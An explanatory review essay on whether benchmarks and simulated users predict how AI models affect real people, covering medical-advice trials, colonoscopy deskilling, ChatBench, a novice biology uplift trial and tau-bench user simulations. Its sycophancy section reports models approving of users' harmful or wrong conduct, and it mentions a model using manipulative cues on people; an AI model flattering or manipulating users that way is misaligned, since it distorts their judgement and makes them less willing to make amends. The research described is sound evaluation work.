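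The correction for a judge's errors that works for benchmarks is fragile when harm is rare. If people labelled 1,000 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is three times the rate of harm in the example. People can learn more by reading a few hundred flagged conversations and counting how many deserve the flag, although Anthropic's privacy rules allow this only with permission. Missed cases are harder to count, because if one unflagged conversation in 2,000 is harmful, a reader has to get through about 2,000 of them to find one.

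### An outcome outside the chat

Records kept for other purposes can show effects that never appear in a chat log. The best-known example concerns image-recognition software used in colonoscopies, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors who get used to it might search less carefully when it is off.

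Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. The centres installed the software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6 percentage points, 95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

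The fall is unlikely to be chance alone, but in the same months the centres were also free to take more patients from their waiting lists, because Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before installation to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, which filled time previously spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. A more worrying possibility is that the new patients had fewer adenomas to find.

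The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also suspects that differences between the patients remained after the statistical adjustment. She points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors inspected the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The data would also have helped show whether the doctors had become less careful.

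Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, below the 28.4% they had found unaided before the software arrived, although the gap could be chance. If the software helps and the patients were alike, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors were searching less carefully even with the software on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI would help to show which. If detection there had fallen by 4 points over the same months, the software could account for only 2 of the 6 points.

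A later Norwegian study did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software, and recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
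| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably worse after the software was gone than before it came. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference from Poland may lie in the timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Any loss of attention might wear off once the software is gone. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.)

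The Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting decline either. For the experienced doctors, who most closely match the Polish ones, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an overlapping interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations about a year and a half after their first ones, on average, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that considers both findings, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Budzyń's team want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

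### Who is in the log, and who controls it

Chat logs cover only people who chose to use a particular product. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ at other companies because other models behave differently and attract different users. Sampling by conversation also gives heavy users more weight, since someone who starts 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to appear in any given draw as someone who starts one. And a person who gives up on a chatbot after a bad experience is missing from later samples, so the measured rate of harm could fall simply because the people who were harmed had left.

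Anthropic's researchers rated each conversation separately and didn't follow users from one to the next. They could see that a user had asked for a message to end a marriage, but not whether she sent it, unless she mentioned it in the same chat. Even a complete chat history wouldn't record what happened in the marriage. Researchers can link logs to surveys, as OpenAI and MIT did in their work on emotional use, or to medical or financial records if users agree. But users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and each link makes users easier to identify.

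Anthropic and OpenAI also control the evidence about their own products, since each chose what to count, how to define it and what to publish. Anthropic has released its prompts and rating scales, so another company could repeat the measurement on its own chatbot, but outsiders can't check the figures for Claude without access to the conversations. Even access might not be enough later, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. For the same reason, its study of trends had to use conversations that users had rated.

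An outside auditor could choose the sample and the definitions, have the company run the classifier on its own computers, and take away only the totals. The auditor would still need to read some conversations, with the users' permission, to check the labels. Without such a check, outsiders can't easily tell whether a drop in reported harm reflects a safer product or a changed definition. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones.

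## Does a model's performance on a test predict what happens to its users?

Developers can test a model before they release it, but they find out what happened to its users only later, if at all, so it matters whether the test predicts the outcome. A test might predict how often users succeed, so that a model with 90% accuracy leaves about 90% of its users with the right answer. Or it might get that rate wrong but still rank models correctly, which would be enough for a developer choosing between two of them. To check either, researchers have to run the same tasks on the same models with and without users.

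### Medical advice with and without a patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

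The Oxford team asked 1,298 British adults to play the patient and randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. For each one, they chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

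The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same questions, with no user involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
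| User chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of these answers were right, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

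The team writes on its project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial shows this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to go for help. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between groups in that decision is nearly six percentage points, so the chatbots may have made it slightly better or worse.

### Where the right answer got lost

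Averaged over the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and 69% when talking with users, while users named one in at most 34.5% of their answers. The share therefore fell by about 26 points between the models working alone and their replies to users, and by at least another 34 points between those replies and the users' answers.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with gallstones, for instance, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

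Two people given the same brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean, Payne and colleagues present this as an example of the model's inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a well-known warning sign of a haemorrhage. A good doctor would have asked the first person about this, so the failure was partly the model's for giving reassurance without checking, as well as the user's for leaving out the detail.

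The second loss is harder to interpret. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. In this trial, therefore, users relied on the models too little in some cases and too much in others.

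The scoring exaggerates the gap between the models alone and the people who used them, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition. A model that names five conditions passes if one is right, while a user who reads all five and names only the one she finds most likely may fail, though her task is harder. The 94.9% therefore measures whether a model can include a right answer among its suggestions, not whether it can tell a patient which one to believe. Choosing a course of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. On that task the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points or more above the people who used them. This gap is still substantial, but it is a fifth of the size of the gap on conditions.

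### Exam questions and simulated patients

The Oxford team also asked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. For the first, they took 236 questions that mentioned the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's score on, say, the pneumonia questions with how people using that model did in the pneumonia scenario.

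For naming conditions, the models did better on the exam than people did with the models' help in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. For choosing a course of action, the models did better in 26 of the 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right. A model's exam score on the subject of a scenario was largely uncorrelated with how well its users did in that scenario.

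That is strong evidence against using an exam score to forecast how well users will do. It is weaker evidence on whether exam scores can rank models. The correlation is across medical conditions, and people may find gallstones harder to recognise than a cold whichever model they use. Some of the exam scores were also imprecise. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, so one answer changed that score by 17 points, and such noise weakens any correlation. A developer would want to know whether users of a better-scoring model do better overall, and a trial of three models whose users performed about equally can't show that.

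For the second test, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and let it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. They ran every combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the human figures. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the course of action, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

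If the simulation had tracked people perfectly, people would have done 10 points better wherever simulated patients did, a slope of 1. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, and the simulated results did not detectably predict which scenarios people would find difficult. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but all six intervals lie below 0.65.

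Adam Mahdi, one of the senior researchers, compares AI systems to new medicines and argues that standardised tests alone can't show whether they are safe for the public (University of Oxford, 2026). His trial supports this for the tests and models it studied. But its participants were only pretending to be ill, which could distort the result in either direction. A person with a real headache would be more frightened and might try harder, but wouldn't have a written description listing all the relevant symptoms. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help.

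### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models were old by the time *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it's unclear whether users would benefit. Greater medical knowledge could hardly have helped users name conditions, because the models on their own already named a relevant one 94.9% of the time. A model that asks better questions and makes clear which of its suggestions matters most could help. Better medical judgment could also help users choose a course of action, since the models on their own chose the right one only 56.3% of the time.

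No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with current models and members of the public, so nobody knows yet whether the gap has narrowed. Researchers have mostly tested newer models without patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. GPT-5.2 runs one of the tools, simulates the patient and acts as the judge. People also rated the tools, but no real patients took part in the conversations. Given the Oxford result, a good score with a simulated patient is weak evidence of how a real one would fare.

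*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) focuses on the first loss. Benchmarks start from an already organized case, while a patient starts with unsorted sensations and worries. The paper calls this difference the "preformulation gap". It tests whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plan, with and without a short added instruction. This test is closer than an exam to what went wrong in Oxford, but it can't measure the second loss because no user has to interpret the reply.

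The gap may also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, who named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, and none of those without it were. Medical training may have taught them what to tell the model and how to weigh its reply, but the cases and the task also differed from those in the Oxford study, which may explain part of the difference. Training also doesn't guarantee success. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

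### Ordinary benchmark questions with real users

Medicine might be a special case, because patients have to describe their own symptoms. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made the same comparison using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. The main study recruited 650 people online. Each person answered some questions alone and others after talking to a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned 10 cents for every right answer.

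The researchers tested the models alone in two ways. When a model had to reply with a single letter, which is the usual method, its score differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using the same model. When it could answer freely, as it would in a chat, the difference shrank to 10 points. So about half of the apparent gap between test scores and users' accuracy came from the answer format, which a benchmark maker can easily change. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of health advice.

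GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered freely on their own, by 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 points among people who first tried the question themselves. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated how much a user would gain by switching. A company might reasonably decide that 5 points aren't worth the cost of the larger model.

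The performance gap between GPT-4o and Llama was smaller when people used the models than when the models answered alone. GPT-4o's users often did worse than GPT-4o alone, while Llama's users caught some of its mistakes. On 44% of questions, people using Llama did better than Llama alone.

Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that a model always got right on its own but that a user of the same model got wrong. GPT-4o gave the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. The main cause was that people asked a related question instead of the benchmark's, leaving out a number, for example. Overall, only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, with the user repeating the question almost exactly, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer.

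In ChatBench most of the trouble arose before the model answered, while in the Oxford study more of it arose afterwards. One likely reason is that a user who sees the right answer to a mathematics question with four options can copy it down, whereas a patient shown two or three possible illnesses still has to choose between them.

ChatBench also includes a direct measure of over-reliance. When people answered first alone and then with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. At those rates, someone who starts with 50 of 100 questions right would gain 27 right answers and lose 5, while someone who starts with 90 right would gain about 5 and lose 9. The rates might differ for the second person, because people who know a subject well may be harder to mislead.

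Predicting users' accuracy on individual questions proved harder than ranking the models. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Random measurement error can't explain a correlation this low. The researchers calculate that if users had performed just like the model, the correlation would still have been about 0.9 with that error.

Adding a simulated user did not necessarily improve predictions. On questions held back for testing, when GPT-4o played the user, the correlation with real results was 0.41 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.39 for those with Llama. Testing the models alone, with free-response answers, gave correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The simulated user made too few of the mistakes that people make. After the researchers fine-tuned it on real conversations, the correlations rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o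 and 0.65 for Llama, though the Llama figure was barely better than the one from testing the model alone.

The researchers set the questions, and people paid to answer 12 of them in a row may put in less effort than someone who wants to know the answers. The workers also had to use the chatbot, even if they wouldn't have chosen to.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest gap between test scores and human results may be in biology, where the concern is misuse, as with the small Los Alamos experiment. Language models outperform experts on some tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. If those scores carried over to users, a beginner with a chatbot should be able to do work that normally takes years of training.

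*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

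The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

The trial can't rule out that the models had an effect. With only nine successes in the whole trial, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant nine or ten successes among the 77 people with models instead of about five.

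Other measures point towards a modest benefit. On four of the five individual tasks, more people succeeded with the models than without. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This comparison is less reliable because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

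Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. Counting steps adds information about partial progress, because the main outcome treats someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who never starts.

Finally, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to the language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a preplanned one. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a fivefold or tenfold increase unlikely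 for these beginners and these language models, though someone who had looked only at the benchmark scores might have expected one.

The models' high scores may have brought users little benefit because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner doesn't know which question to ask or how to recognise a bad reply. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. But participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture, so lack of use alone doesn't explain the result.

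The models' own errors caused part of the failure. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, although the researchers had picked them partly for their scores on questions about cloning DNA. Participants with the models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The benchmark scores overstated what the models could do on a real task, even apart from the effect of users' inexperience.

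The trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill with them are changing.

### Flattery, measured in the model and in the user

In these three studies, a model's good score overstated the benefit to its users. A test of bad behaviour can fit human results better if both measure the same thing. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined flattery in both models and people, focusing on replies that approve of what the user has done, even if they contain no false statement.

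One benchmark measures how often a model explicitly affirms the user's action, as a share of the replies that clearly affirm it or clearly don't. Researchers applied it to 11 models with three sets of prompts. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that each of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models affirmed the act in 47% of cases.

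Cheng and colleagues summarize this by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. A proportional increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero because the researchers kept only posts whose authors the community had condemned.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model the researchers had made either flattering or critical. They checked that the flattering version affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

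After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends (0.22 to 0.75). The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. People still rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the flattering model again.

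The benchmark and the live experiment in this work support each other because they use the same definition of approval. The benchmark measures how often commercial models approve of what users have done, and the experiment measures what happens to people who talk to a model that approves about as often. In the DeepMind policy experiments, by contrast, a model that used over three times as many manipulative cues had no detectably greater effect. One possible reason is that the cues cover many different techniques, some of which may put people off, while approval pushes people in one direction.

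Even this evidence has gaps. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference of 1.03 points could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, and according to a 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes. Some participants who came away feeling that they were in the right may have been correct. The imagined quarrels partly address this problem, since outsiders had judged the participant's side to be wrong, but they were someone else's quarrels.

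The experiments also don't show how much harm changes with the benchmark score, because participants talked to either a flattering model or a critical one. If a new version of a chatbot affirmed users in 35% of cases instead of 50%, we couldn't tell from these results whether the harm had fallen by a third, disappeared or stayed about the same.

### What result would settle the question

To test whether a flattery benchmark predicts harm, researchers could randomly assign people to versions of one model that affirm users in, say, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of conversations about a conflict, or to a group that thinks the conflict over without AI. If people's certainty that they are in the right rises steadily with the rate of affirmation, a developer can use the benchmark to estimate how much an update reduces the harm. If certainty jumps at 30% and then stays level, cutting the rate from 70% to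 50% would improve the score without reducing the harm.

For medical advice, the Oxford design needs more models. Researchers could take eight models with widely differing test scores and record in advance the test's prediction of how well each model's users will do. A test with no predictive value has a one in six chance of putting three models in the right order, but only a one in 40,320 chance with eight. Collecting 600 answers for each model, and for a control group using ordinary search, would require 2,700 people at two scenarios each. The margin of error for each group would be about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model whose users are right 43% of the time from one whose users are right 55% of the time.

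If the test and the user results put the eight models in nearly the same order, that would justify using the test to choose between models. Using it to predict how well users will do would also require that the relation found in those eight models correctly predict the result for a ninth, released later. Testers should run that ninth model in the form the public uses, since *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores obtained through the interface programmers use may not hold for the chatbot itself. If a model gained 20 points on the test but a large trial ruled out any worthwhile gain for its users, developers should stop citing the test as evidence that the model helps patients.

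In biology, policymakers mainly want to know whether a model gives beginners dangerous abilities. To rule that out, they would have to decide beforehand how large an increase they could tolerate, and the whole interval around the estimated increase would have to fall below that threshold. Hong and colleagues' upper limit was 2.62, which is reassuring only to someone who had already decided that multiplying a beginner's chance of success by that much was acceptable.

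## Do simulated people react to AI as real people do?

In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people did. Medicine may be an unfair test, because a language model playing a layperson can't easily avoid using its medical knowledge. Two groups of researchers have compared simulated and real users on tasks about as simple as returning an online order, which takes no expertise.

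### Real and simulated customers

Both groups used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline. The agent is a language model that can look up and change records in the company's database. The customer, normally a second language model, follows written instructions, for example to return a delivered order. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and its messages contain the information the customer needed.

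Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one of 22, and gave each person four shopping tasks from a pool of 18. To choose the pool, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer and took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%.

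With American customers, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%. This is close to the simulated average, but the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks that had succeeded three times out of five.

These comparisons probably make the simulation look worse than it is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five trial runs. The agent therefore probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance, and a fresh set of simulated runs would have produced some successes too.

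The differences between groups don't have this problem, because everyone's tasks came from the same set. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over it was nearly 19 percentage points, though one of those two groups had only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, with no detectable difference between countries. The simulated customer gives only one overall success rate, so a developer who relied on it would not know that the agent served some customers worse than others.

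The result also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 shopping and airline tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The study measured how customers wrote with word lists and pattern matching. These methods are only approximate, but some of the differences between people and simulators are too large to be explained by measurement error.

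| Share of the customer's messages | Real customers | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers were curt and often vague. They might open by asking for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer would give a full name, email address, order number and date. When something went wrong, some people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", whereas simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. The simulators also resembled one another more than people did.

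Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode". The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation gave lower rates than people did. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

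They also combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. This average can mislead, because a simulator may do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-4o was among the least human simulators in style, scoring 31.5 out of 100 compared with 87.4 for people. Yet its style apparently had little effect on whether the agent completed the task. Across levels of difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its success rates with people by only 9.6 points on average, and two groups of people differed by 8.1.

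Other work also finds that simulated users can resemble people in one respect but not another. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the human side of 795 real conversations. Some models that LLM judges rated as realistic still differed from people in how varied their vocabulary was, and the realism scores changed with the choice of judge.

Telling simulators to behave more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that an instruction to be less polite could bring simulated success rates closer to those of the groups the simulator had matched worst. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a fuller description of how real customers behave and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its writing became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its success rates matched people's less well.

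### From failed tasks to harm

Both studies measure task success, not harm. A failed return does little harm, and an agent could complete every task while misleading customers about their rights. The findings suggest how a simulated test could misjudge harm, but not whether it would understate or overstate it. Simulated users who state every detail at the start give a chatbot less opportunity to make a dangerous guess, so the test would miss harm that begins with a vague question. But if they never object, they may also be easier to mislead than real people, and the test would then exaggerate the harm. In the DeepMind manipulation study, the model used more than twice as many manipulative cues on simulated participants as on people.

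In a result that comes closer to interaction harm, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this as a fault in the scoring, which requires one exact final database state, and note that later audits found errors in the benchmark. But some of these customers may have believed that the agent had done something it hadn't. That would be misinformation uptake, which researchers could count by asking customers what they think happened and checking their answers against the database.

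Simulated customers wouldn't be a reliable source for such beliefs. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations afterwards, its ratings were slightly lower than people's for task completion but much higher for the experience. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length.

### Relying on an unfinished answer

So far one study has tested directly whether language models can stand in for people in an experiment on reliance. It reruns an experiment from *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), in which people played a quiz with an AI agent. Players saw a question and the opening words of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer itself. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say that they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. The points did not affect their pay.

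In the experiment that Wang and Hu later replayed, 50 people each answered 90 questions, 18 in each of five subjects. Players couldn't see the answer, so they had to rely on the question and how the agent came across. The researchers took the agent's opening phrases from those that nine language models wrote most often, and sorted them into certain, moderately certain ("I believe it's...") and uncertain ("It could be...").

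Averaged across subjects, people relied on 87% of the answers that began by expressing certainty and 9% of those that began by expressing doubt. The subject mattered less than the wording. When the agent sounded less than certain, people relied on it about 5 to 10 percentage points more often in mathematics and algebra than in philosophy, religion or law, perhaps because they think of computers as good at math.

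Two further experiments, each with 50 new people, showed that the same words can affect people differently depending on the setting. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7 points on average. People relied on moderately certain phrases about five points less when the agent usually sounded certain, presumably because "I think it's..." then sounded like a warning.

All these figures measure reliance, not over-reliance, because they don't separate the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. They still matter for over-reliance, because if people accept nearly nine in ten answers that sound certain, an agent that sounds certain when wrong will often mislead them.

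### The replay with language models

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same 90 questions to language models. They first asked small models to state a decision. One, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), never relied on the agent, while another relied on it for nearly every question. They then tried a more careful method on four models with up to 72 billion parameters. They offered "rely" and "look it up" as options A and B, recorded the probability the model gave each letter, and swapped the letters to cancel any preference for A or B. Mistral Small came closest to people. The table gives reliance rates for three of the five subjects.

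| Agent's wording | Subject | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Mathematics | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Certain | Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.6% | 13.1% |
| Certain | Law | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Moderate | Mathematics | 58.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate | Philosophy | 52.7% | 45.1% | 6.2% |
| Moderate | Law | 49.6% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Uncertain | Mathematics | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
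| Uncertain | Philosophy | 6.2% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Uncertain | Law | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Across all 15 combinations of wording and subject, Mistral Small's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 points. Wang and Hu estimate that two separate samples of 50 people would differ from each other by about 2.5 points.

A model that gets the rates wrong could still be useful to a researcher if it gets the differences between subject areas right. Wang and Hu tested this by comparing every pair of subject areas within each class of wording. When the agent sounded certain, for example, people relied on it 1.0 point more in mathematics than in philosophy, while Mistral Small relied on it 9.4 points less, an error of 10.4 points. Mistral Small was the best of the four models, but its average error over all 30 comparisons was 8.3 points. That is more than the 3.5 points by which two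 human samples would be expected to differ, and more than the 4.6-point error from assuming that the subject area makes no difference.

Mistral Small's differences between mathematics and law were 9.8, 11.3 and 6.2 points for the three classes of wording, close to the human figures of 6.8, 8.9 and 7.3. A researcher who compared only those two subjects would have missed the model's errors, which appear when philosophy is included.

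Mistral Small also ranked the 15 combinations in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order. But most of that correlation comes from ranking confident wording above hesitant wording. A ranking based only on people's preference for confident wording, ignoring the subject, would reach 0.94.

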